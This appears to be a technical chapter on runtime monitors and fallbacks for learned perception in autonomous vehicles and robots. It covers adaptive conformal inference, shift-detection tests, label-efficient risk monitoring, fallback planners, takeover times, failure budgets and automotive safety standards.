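Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about how the inputs change, but it must be given the outcome of each case. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the method for predictions in general. The version here limits misses and counts each dangerous case with a known outcome as one step.

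The check keeps a permitted miss level, which starts at the target. A level of 0.2 puts the threshold where a fifth of the recorded dangerous cases would fall below it. After each dangerous case, the check updates the level:

new level = old level + γ × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the check missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and γ is the step size. With a target of 0.2 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.04, which lowers the threshold and makes alarms more likely. A catch raises the level by 0.01. These changes cancel out if the check catches four cases for each one it misses, a miss rate of 20%.

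The level can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the check raises an alarm every time, so it can't miss and the level rises again. Above 1, it never raises an alarm, so the next dangerous case is a miss and the level falls. This is enough to prove that, after T steps:

|observed miss rate − target| ≤ (max{starting level, 1 − starting level} + γ) / (γ × T)

In the example, the right-hand side is (0.8 + 0.05) / (0.05 × T), or 17/T, the same term as in Cao and Bansal's limit for their robot filter. After 100 dangerous cases, the observed miss rate is therefore at most 37%. Lin and colleagues use a version with separate limits for deviations above and below the target. The miss rate can exceed the target by at most 5/T, which lowers the limit after 100 cases to 25%. The 17/T limits only how far the miss rate can fall below the target, which is harmless.

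Stricter targets take longer. If the target miss rate is 0.001 and engineers want the observed rate to be within 0.001 of it, the formula requires about 21,000 dangerous cases with known outcomes, with γ still at 0.05. If the main function makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours, collecting that many cases takes about 21 million hours of driving.

If engineers care only about too many misses, about 1,020 cases are enough, but the check meets the limit by becoming useless for a very long time after a miss. A single miss lowers the level from 0.001 to about −0.049, and each catch then raises it by only 0.00005. The check therefore raises an alarm on every input until it has processed about 980 more dangerous cases.

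### How an average hides misses in fog

The guarantee covers the average over all steps, not any particular stretch of road. Suppose a car's safety check has a target miss rate of 0.2 and misses all five dangerous cases in a patch of fog. The level falls from 0.20 to 0. After the fog, the check catches the next 20 dangerous cases, which brings the level back to 0.20 just as the car enters another patch of fog. If this pattern repeats, the check misses every dangerous case in fog while its overall miss rate is exactly the 20% target.

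A long easy period can make the next run of misses longer. If the check catches every dangerous case in clear weather, the level keeps rising, because the method is designed to hold the miss rate at 20% rather than minimize it. From the highest level the rule allows, the check could miss 26 cases in a row before the level fell below zero. A larger step size shortens such a run but also makes the threshold fluctuate more.

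*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the long-run average as a weaker guarantee than the ordinary one. Gibbs and Candès also gave a bound for shorter periods, but according to *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), it assumed that the size of the shift was known, that the data came from a specific kind of random process, and that the prediction model stayed fixed. The 2022 paper removes these assumptions, though its own bound on local error rates still requires the probability of an error to change smoothly with the level.

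Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the outcome is known every day. They predicted a range for a stock's daily volatility and aimed to be right 90% of the time. With a fixed level, the ranges for the US mortgage company Fannie Mae fell short of this target during the 2008 financial crisis, but the adaptive method stayed close to it on average over two years. Two years is a long averaging period for a car, and the rule can adjust only for misses that somebody discovers. Streaming Failure Forecasting applies the rule to successful episodes instead, so it controls false alarms and not misses.

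### Predicting collisions with disturbed sensors

Lin and colleagues used the adaptive method to predict collisions in two driving simulations. In one, a small car drove around a square corridor using 21 laser distance measurements. In the other, a race car shared a two-lane track with other vehicles. A network predicted the car's path over the next five steps. The monitor then calculated a predicted safety margin, which is the smallest distance to an obstacle along that path minus a required distance. It raised an alarm if the margin was smaller than an allowance for error, C.

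The researchers compared several ways of setting C. Ordinary conformal prediction keeps C fixed, while the adaptive method updates it during the drive, with a target error of 10% and a step size of 0.005. In another version, they collected paths that the network had predicted badly, trained additional networks on them, and had the monitor switch to the network that best fitted the current situation. The table shows the miss rates, calculated from the reported shares of violations predicted.

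| Conditions | No allowance | Fixed allowance | Adaptive allowance | Adaptive, with additional networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, as in training | 60% | 34% | 10% | not needed |
| Small car, 5 laser measurements missing | 52% | 44% | 44% | 6% |
| Small car, noisy laser measurements | 21% | 10% | 4% | 2% |
| Race car, up to five other vehicles | 18% | 10% | 3% | 2% |

In the second row, which is the most informative, the adaptive method met its guarantee, but the monitor still missed 44% of the violations, no fewer than with a fixed allowance. The guarantee covers errors in the predicted margin, averaged over all steps. With the fixed allowance, the prediction was already good enough on 88% of steps, close to the 90% target, so the adaptive rule had little to correct. The bad predictions were concentrated at the corners of the corridor, where a collision was most likely, which is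 the same problem as in the fog example.

The additional networks solved it by making better predictions at the corners. They also warned earlier, on average 4.8 steps before a violation instead of 3.1. However, 24% of the alarms in that row were false, as were 41% of those for the race car. The networks had also learned from drives under the same disturbance, so the 6% miss rate applies to a monitor that has had time to collect such drives. When the laser measurements first disappear, the miss rate is closer to 44%.

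Lin and colleagues also prove a guarantee for drives on which the monitor never raises an alarm. With their settings, the average probability that the car keeps the required distance is at least 0.9 − 21/T over T steps. For a drive of 200 steps, this bound is 79.5%, which is far too low for a safety claim. The method also assumes that the positions of the car and the obstacles are known exactly. A real car gets the obstacles' positions from its main function, and if that function misses a pedestrian, the predicted margin doesn't account for them.

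### Alarms for a change in the inputs

Engineers can also test continuously whether the assumption behind a guarantee still holds. They need a sequential test for this, because an ordinary test repeated every minute would soon produce a false alarm. A conformal test martingale is a sequential test that works like a betting game. *WATCH* (2025) describes these martingales as continually checking whether the data are exchangeable.

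The game starts with a wealth of 1. Each new score gets a value p, roughly the share of reference scores that are at least as extreme. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One common bet multiplies the wealth by:

0.3 × p^(−0.7)

An ordinary score with p = 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 0.49, and an extreme one with p = 0.01 multiplies it by 7.5. If nothing has changed, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, however often engineers look, as with the ratio in the sequential test of a miss rate. Engineers can therefore raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 20.

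The test can react slowly because the wealth shrinks during normal operation, typically to about 10^−22 after 100 scores. Raising it to 20 would then take about 27 scores with p = 0.01. Practical versions continually start new games, but they need a higher threshold to allow for the number of games.

These tests detect changes in the inputs or scores, so, like OOD scores, they can raise an alarm at a harmless change, such as snow in the images, and miss a change that leaves the images looking the same. *WATCH* proposes a weighted version that adapts to mild shifts and is meant to raise an alarm only for more serious ones.

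Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested shift alarms on four classifiers that flag harmful text. A monitor compared recent scores with a reference set while the content switched suddenly from harmless to mostly harmful. In 87% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and none on unchanged content. With a window of 100 scores, it detected the switch after about 40 texts on average. One classifier's monitor had a false-alarm rate that rose from 4% to 23% on a more varied mix of harmless text, and setting the threshold on representative text lowered it to 3%. Recalibrating the classifiers was harder. For three of them, the method that estimated weights for the old texts separated old from new perfectly and gave every old text the same minimum weight, so the correction did nothing, without raising an error. Compressing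 the texts' features to 32 numbers before estimating the weights largely fixed this for two classifiers on the one kind of shift tested.

### Watching the error rate with few labels

A monitor that learns some outcomes can test for harm directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced such a test in 2022, and *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) builds on it. The monitor estimates the average error rate since deployment and calculates a lower bound that is valid at all times. It raises an alarm if:

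lower bound on the error rate since deployment > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance

An error here can be any event that engineers can recognise afterwards, including a silent failure. The guarantee limits the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm if the average error rate has stayed within the tolerance, but not how long the monitor takes to detect a real increase.

Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, which makes the test slower to detect a rise in failures after a long safe record. Suppose the silent failure rate is 1% over the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 11%. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the average has to reach 2% before the test detects the change. That takes another 1,111 cases, even if the monitor has the true outcome of every case. If the jump had come after 1,000 cases, it would have taken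 111.

Outcomes also take a lot of work to collect, since a person usually has to determine them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction-powered inference to reduce the number needed. A second model guesses the outcomes of the unlabelled inputs, and the method uses the labelled inputs to correct that model's average error. The method can also learn from earlier steps how much to rely on the second model. Its guarantee against false alarms holds even if the guesses are poor.

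Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on a classifier of small photographs while gradually increasing the image noise. At each step, the monitor received one labelled and 15 unlabelled photographs. The average error rate rose above the tolerated level at step 600.

| Monitor | Alarm |
|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | about step 800 |
| Labelled and unlabelled photographs | about step 760 |
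| Unlabelled photographs only | none during the test |

The unlabelled photographs shortened the delay modestly, from 200 steps to 160. By the time of the alarm, the monitor had used about 760 labels. The researchers allowed up to a 25% probability of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have delayed the alarm further. In another test, on a question-answering language model, the true error rate passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came on average at step 509 with the weakest second model and step 450 with the strongest.

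After such an alarm, engineers need outcomes from the new conditions to set a new threshold. As before, they need 59 new dangerous cases for a miss rate of 5% with 95% confidence. Han and colleagues calculate that protecting 60 categories at once, with a 10% error limit in each and 95% confidence in all of them together, takes at least 74 new labelled cases per category. If engineers label inputs as they arrive and the rarest category makes up 1% of them, they have to label about 7,400 inputs to collect its 74 cases. With little more than the minimum number of cases, the lists of plausible labels were 4.4 times as long as those from ordinary calibration on the same cases. With 149 cases per category, they were still 2.3 times as long.

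## From an alarm to a safety claim for the whole system

An alarm prevents an accident only if it comes early enough and triggers a fallback that works. The share of the main function's dangerous errors that the whole system handles is therefore a product:

P(handled) = P(alarm) × P(in time, given an alarm) × P(fallback works, given a timely alarm)

Suppose a check raises an alarm for 99% of dangerous errors, 95% of those alarms leave enough time to act, and the fallback works in 90% of those cases. The system then handles 84.6% of dangerous errors and fails to handle 15.4%. A perfect check would reduce that failure rate only to 14.5%.

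Ferreira and colleagues found that most research on monitors for learned perception stops at raising an alarm. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) argues that roboticists should judge the competence of the whole robot in unfamiliar conditions. Sinha and co-author Marco Pavone have since helped build several systems that combine detection with a fallback.

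### A fallback that does not need the failed camera

A drone that loses its vision above a busy road cannot safely land there. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) therefore requires the fallback to work with only the measurements that remain reliable when the perception network fails. The fallback must end in a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can stay safe using those measurements alone. A drone that has landed in a field is in such a state, and so is an aircraft that has stopped on a runway.

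The method builds on model predictive control (MPC), which plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. At each step, the method computes one plan for the task and another that leads to a recovery set. Both plans must begin with the same action, so the robot never takes a step that leaves it without a fallback. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot carries out the rest of the last fallback plan. In a simulation with a perfect monitor, a drone slowed down before a road and crossed only once it had a plan for landing safely on the far side. Another drone, which computed its fallback only after losing its vision, came down on the road.

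With a real monitor, the researchers set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on recorded runs in which perception failed. They use the score at the first failed step of each run, so a later alarm counts as a miss. With N such runs and a chosen level δ:

P(system stays safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(N + 1) − D

D is the total variation distance between the distribution of failures in calibration and the distribution in operation. It is zero if the conditions stay the same and both use the same controller. Otherwise its size is unknown, so the formula describes how a shift weakens the guarantee, but engineers cannot use it to calculate by how much.

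The researchers tested the method on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. They had trained its perception network on 40,000 images from clear mornings, but the weather could worsen during a run. As a fallback, the aircraft braked to a stop. They calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed within its limit at every setting, and there were almost no false alarms even with a limit of 5%. When they limited the failure probability of the whole system to 10%, no aircraft left the runway. More than 80% of the aircraft that stopped would have left the runway without the fallback.

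This fallback needs only the aircraft's speed, which the simulator always supplied correctly. The guarantee also assumes that engineers know how strongly outside disturbances can affect the aircraft's motion. Rain that obscures a camera's view also makes a runway slippery, so a real aircraft's fallback would need to allow for a longer stopping distance.

### Time to choose a fallback

Choosing between several fallbacks can take longer than detecting the problem. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system that divides the work between two models. A small language model converts a description of the scene into a list of numbers, which a detector compares with lists stored from normal operation. This check can run 20 times a second. If the scene is too unfamiliar, a larger model judges whether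 it is dangerous and, if so, selects a fallback. While the larger model runs, the robot follows a path from which it can still reach every available fallback, which generally means slowing down.

The researchers compared three planners in 500 simulated drone scenarios.

| Planner | Drone reached the chosen recovery area |
|---|---|
| Computes a fallback only after detecting a danger | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, which ignores the delay | 23% |
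| AESOP | 100% |

The results are good evidence that a planner has to allow for the delay. But the 100% measures only whether the drone reached the area that the language model chose, and the simulation assumed an answer within 1.5 seconds. On real hardware, GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds when it reasoned step by step, and the smaller GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds. At its average simulated speed of 2.5 metres per second, the drone would fly 47 metres in 18.9 seconds. In a separate test on written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate option but still dismissed 11% of the dangerous anomalies.

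The delay is shorter if the slow reasoning happens before the alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called FORTRESS that works this way. While a drone is flying normally, one model marks possible landing places in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds, and another lists types of danger, such as high temperature, which takes 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, the drone only has to plan a path, which took 1.3 seconds on average in hardware tests.

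A stored landing place may no longer be safe when the alarm comes. FORTRESS therefore compares the listed dangers with descriptions of what is near the planned path, which takes about a hundredth of a second. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, this comparison recognised 51% to 82% of the dangerous descriptions, depending on which of three language models converted the text into numbers. A fallback plan can therefore still lead into a danger that the comparison missed.

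### How quickly drivers take over

Many cars rely on the driver as their fallback. In conditionally automated driving, the driver may do something else until the car signals them to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) review 100 articles on how long drivers take to do so. They measure takeover time from that signal to the driver's first conscious steering or braking input.

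In one analysis in the review, which covers 520 takeover cases from the literature, the mean takeover time ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds between studies and averaged 2.72 seconds. In reports from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers in real cars, the mean was 1.14 seconds, presumably because many of the drivers were trained testers watching the road.

The warning has to be longer than the takeover time because the driver still needs time to avoid the hazard after touching the controls. Studies recommend warnings of 5 to 15 seconds, from which Liang and colleagues calculate an average margin of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In the resulting 8.65 seconds, a car covers 120 metres at 50 km/h and 288 metres at 120 km/h. A check that recognises glare only once the camera is blinded cannot give that much warning, and the alerts in the Tesla crashes also came too late.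 But if a request comes much earlier, drivers can mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it.

The average also doesn't show that, in most studies, a minority of drivers take much longer than the rest. If 2% of drivers need more time than the warning gives them, the fallback fails in at least 2% of cases, however good the check is.

### What false alarms cost

Engineers can gain time by lowering the alarm threshold, but this causes more false alarms. A check that scores ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour. If the main function makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours, there are 360,000 false alarms for every dangerous error. Reducing false alarms to one in 100 hours would require a rate of about one in 3.6 million frames.

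Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If frames were independent, the probability of five false alarms in a row would be one in 10 billion. Neighbouring frames are too similar for that calculation to hold, so the real improvement is much smaller. Waiting for the fifth frame also delays the alarm by 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 6 metres.

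A mild first response makes false alarms less disruptive. AESOP initially only slows the robot down, and the larger model can then dismiss a harmless anomaly. But the tests on written scenarios used a threshold set to flag 5% of normal observations. At 20 observations a second, that would be one flag a second on average, and a drone that slowed down for each would rarely fly at full speed.

False alarms can also cause accidents. Suppose one unnecessary emergency stop in 100,000 leads to a serious collision. A car that makes one such stop every 100 hours would then average one collision from this cause every 10 million hours. High availability, which Ferreira and colleagues include among the basic requirements for a safety monitor, therefore matters for safety as well as for commercial reasons.

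### A failure budget

A failure budget divides a target for the whole system among its parts. Suppose the target is at most one hazardous silent failure in 10 million hours, and the main function makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. To count every error that the system fails to handle, the budget treats a late alarm or a failed fallback like a silent failure. The check and the fallback together may then fail in one case out of 10,000:

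1 in 1,000 hours × 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

Engineers could divide this allowance as follows. The last column shows how many failure-free cases would support each limit with 95% confidence.

| What goes wrong | Permitted share of cases | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 4 in 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Alarm too late | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Fallback fails | 3 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
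| Any of these | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

By the zero-failure bound, verifying the check's target in the bottom row requires 30,000 dangerous errors, which would take 30 million hours of driving to collect. Testing the whole system directly would take just as long. The check has a much easier target than the whole system, but it is tested only when the main function fails, and the two effects cancel out. Proving each part separately on natural failures would take even longer, because each part has a smaller allowance.

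At 25 mph, 30 million hours is 750 million miles, and Waymo's fleet would need almost four years to drive that far at its early 2026 pace. Conformal calibration has the same problem, since a failure limit of one in 10,000 would require about 10,000 recorded perception failures.

### What would shorten the test

Engineers can provoke failures instead of waiting for them. The fallback is the easiest part to test this way, because engineers can trigger an alarm on a test track whenever they like. Ten cars that each make 100 stops a day would complete 100,000 stops in 100 days. The tests would have to include darkness, rain and worn tyres as often as they accompany real alarms.

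Provoking errors of the main function is harder, because the provoked errors must represent the natural ones very closely. Suppose engineers provoke 30,000 errors with glare, fog and partly hidden pedestrians, and the check misses none. If one natural error in 1,000 is of a kind they did not think of, and the check always misses that kind, the check's true miss rate is at least one in 1,000. That is ten times the allowance for the check and fallback together, and the test would not reveal it.

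Independence could also shorten the test. If two checks each miss 1% of the errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error in one case out of 10,000. Showing a 1% miss rate takes about 300 errors, and the same errors can serve for both checks, so 300,000 hours would be enough. This calculation leaves no allowance for late alarms or a failed fallback. The misses also have to be almost exactly independent. If a shared cause, such as a dirty windscreen, makes both checks miss the same error in only 0.5% of cases, their joint miss rate is fifty times the limit.

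A test with 300 errors would probably reveal a common cause that frequent, but not one that affects one case in 1,000. Engineers would again need thousands of errors to rule out the rarer cause by counting. They must therefore argue for independence mainly from how the checks work, for example from their use of different sensors, separate power supplies and software without shared parts. This is hard to argue convincingly, given the evidence that diverse systems often fail together.

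### Numerical targets in standards and regulations

The failure rates in standards and regulations are mostly for hardware or whole vehicles. ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. For the most critical functions, its target is fewer than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. This target applies to faults such as a broken memory chip, but not to a network that misreads a foggy image while every chip works correctly.

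Civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours applies to aircraft functions. For conventional software, aviation authorities require a level of rigour in development instead of a measured failure rate. For driverless cars, the EU's 2022 approval rules give one death per 10 million hours of operation as an indicative criterion, but manufacturers may use other measures. This rate equals the target in the budget above, although it is a rate of deaths rather than silent failures.

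None of these numbers is a permitted miss rate for a learned check, so a manufacturer has to derive one from the vehicle's target, as in the budget, and defend every assumption in the derivation.

### What the process rules require

For learned components, the standards mainly prescribe work for manufacturers to do and document. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, because a function performs too poorly for the situation or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Manufacturers must look for conditions that trigger such hazards, set their own acceptance criteria and show that the remaining risk meets them. The standard applies both to a pedestrian detector that fails in glare and to a safety check that fails at the same time.

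ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for learned components, the selection and quality of data, testing, and monitoring in operation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning similarly requires applicants to define the conditions in which a learned component may operate, monitor whether its inputs stay within them, and estimate how much its performance could drop on new data.

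UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument that links safety claims to evidence. Assessors check whether the argument is complete and whether the evidence supports it. The standard sets no pass mark for driving performance.

The newest rules for driverless cars follow the same pattern. A United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft required a system to be free of unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Any numerical version of this requirement depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, as the comparisons between Waymo and human drivers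 showed.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists its main requirements as a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' report of a March meeting describes the drafts as relying more on these than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria". An amendment proposed two weeks before the vote would add two requirements that bear directly on the failure budget. According to GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would have to describe how a system responds to failures, including its fallback and the diversity of its components, and document the limits of each simulation tool.

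The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). They consist of a regulation for approving vehicles and a global technical regulation, which each country must implement through its own rulemaking, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. China, which helped draft the technical regulation, is preparing mandatory standards with more detailed requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). A guidance document on what evidence would satisfy the UN rules was still a draft in mid-2026. Its next review was scheduled for September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

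These process rules can expose a missing test or an unsupported assumption. But a manufacturer could follow all of them and still have a check with a high miss rate in a condition nobody thought to test.

### A safety case with a failure rate that changes

The top claim in a safety case for the budget would be that the car has at most one hazardous silent failure in 10 million hours. Separate claims would cover the main function's error rate, the miss rate, the lead time and the fallback. Another would state that the test cases represent real operation. Each claim needs its own evidence, and new evidence from operation can strengthen or weaken the claim.

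Suppose the evidence for a check before launch is one miss in 1,000 dangerous errors. In the first year, reviewers find 200 more errors, two of which the check missed. A simple update pools the counts:

new estimate = (1 + 2) / (1,000 + 200) = 0.25%

If the safety case permits 0.2%, the claim no longer holds. The operator might then keep the cars out of the conditions where the misses occurred. UL 4600 supports this kind of response through safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds linked to claims in the safety case.

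Pooling assumes that the old and new cases are equally relevant. If the cars have moved to another city, the old evidence should count for less. If it gets a tenth of its original weight, the estimate rises to (0.1 + 2) / (100 + 200), or 0.7%. The estimate also depends on the reviewers finding the misses. If they notice every error that set off an alarm but only half of the silent ones, the miss rate will look about half as high as it is.

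*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) updates a safety assessment during the drive. Its example is a platoon in which a network reads speed signs. A platoon is a line of automated vehicles that follow a human-driven one. A monitor called SafeML compares the colour values of each sign image with those of training images that have the predicted label. It flags the image as unreliable if the difference is statistically significant in any colour channel.

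The flag is one input to a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which evidence about one changes the probabilities of others. Other inputs include the vehicle's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data. The network outputs a probability for each of six states, from fully safe to a critical failure of the learned component. In one scenario without a flag, "fully safe" was the most likely state at 42%, and critical failure had a probability of 4%. With a flag, the probability of critical failure rose to 54%, even though speed and distance were acceptable, and the vehicle would switch to a simpler form of cruise control.

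The example shows how a check's output can become part of a larger safety argument, but the evidence is thin. It comes from a simulated platoon and a handful of sign images. In two of the eight flagged scenarios, the classifier had read the sign correctly, and according to the paper, SafeML also occasionally misses. Comparing colour values will detect a very dark image, but probably not an unfamiliar symbol in ordinary colours.

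The method also keeps the assumed relation between a flag and a failure fixed while it updates the probable state of the vehicle, so it does not learn a failure rate from experience. A safety case would need a second, slower update, in which engineers use reviewed outcomes to correct that relation. The UN rules require monitoring after deployment, which could supply these outcomes if it covers errors that did not end in a crash.

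### Whether such numbers lend false precision

A probability with several decimal places can make a guess look like a measurement. The platoon study gives the probability of a critical failure as 54.08%. The same figure appears in six of the eight flagged scenarios, with different signs, because the network receives only a yes-or-no flag, not a measure of how unusual the image was. The result also depends on probabilities that someone chose or estimated beforehand. A failure budget has the same weakness because it multiplies several uncertain rates into one precise-looking number. Managers or regulators may then treat that number as settled and stop asking about untested conditions.

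But somebody has to decide whether the car may drive, and a decision made without numbers depends on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. Engineers can also give ranges. Suppose they believe that the main function makes a dangerous error once every 500 to 2,000 hours, and that the check and fallback fail in one of every 3,000 to 20,000 of those cases. The combined rate is then once every 1.5 million to 40 million hours. This range includes the target of once every 10 million hours, but also rates almost seven times as high, so the engineers could not claim to have met the target.

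This reply is convincing for comparing designs and for noticing that a system has become worse. It is weaker for claims of very low failure rates, which operation can refute much sooner than it can confirm. If a check and fallback fail in only one case out of 10,000, the chance of seeing any failure in 300 cases is 3%. A single failure would therefore cast serious doubt on the claim, whereas 300 successes would show only that the rate is below 1%.
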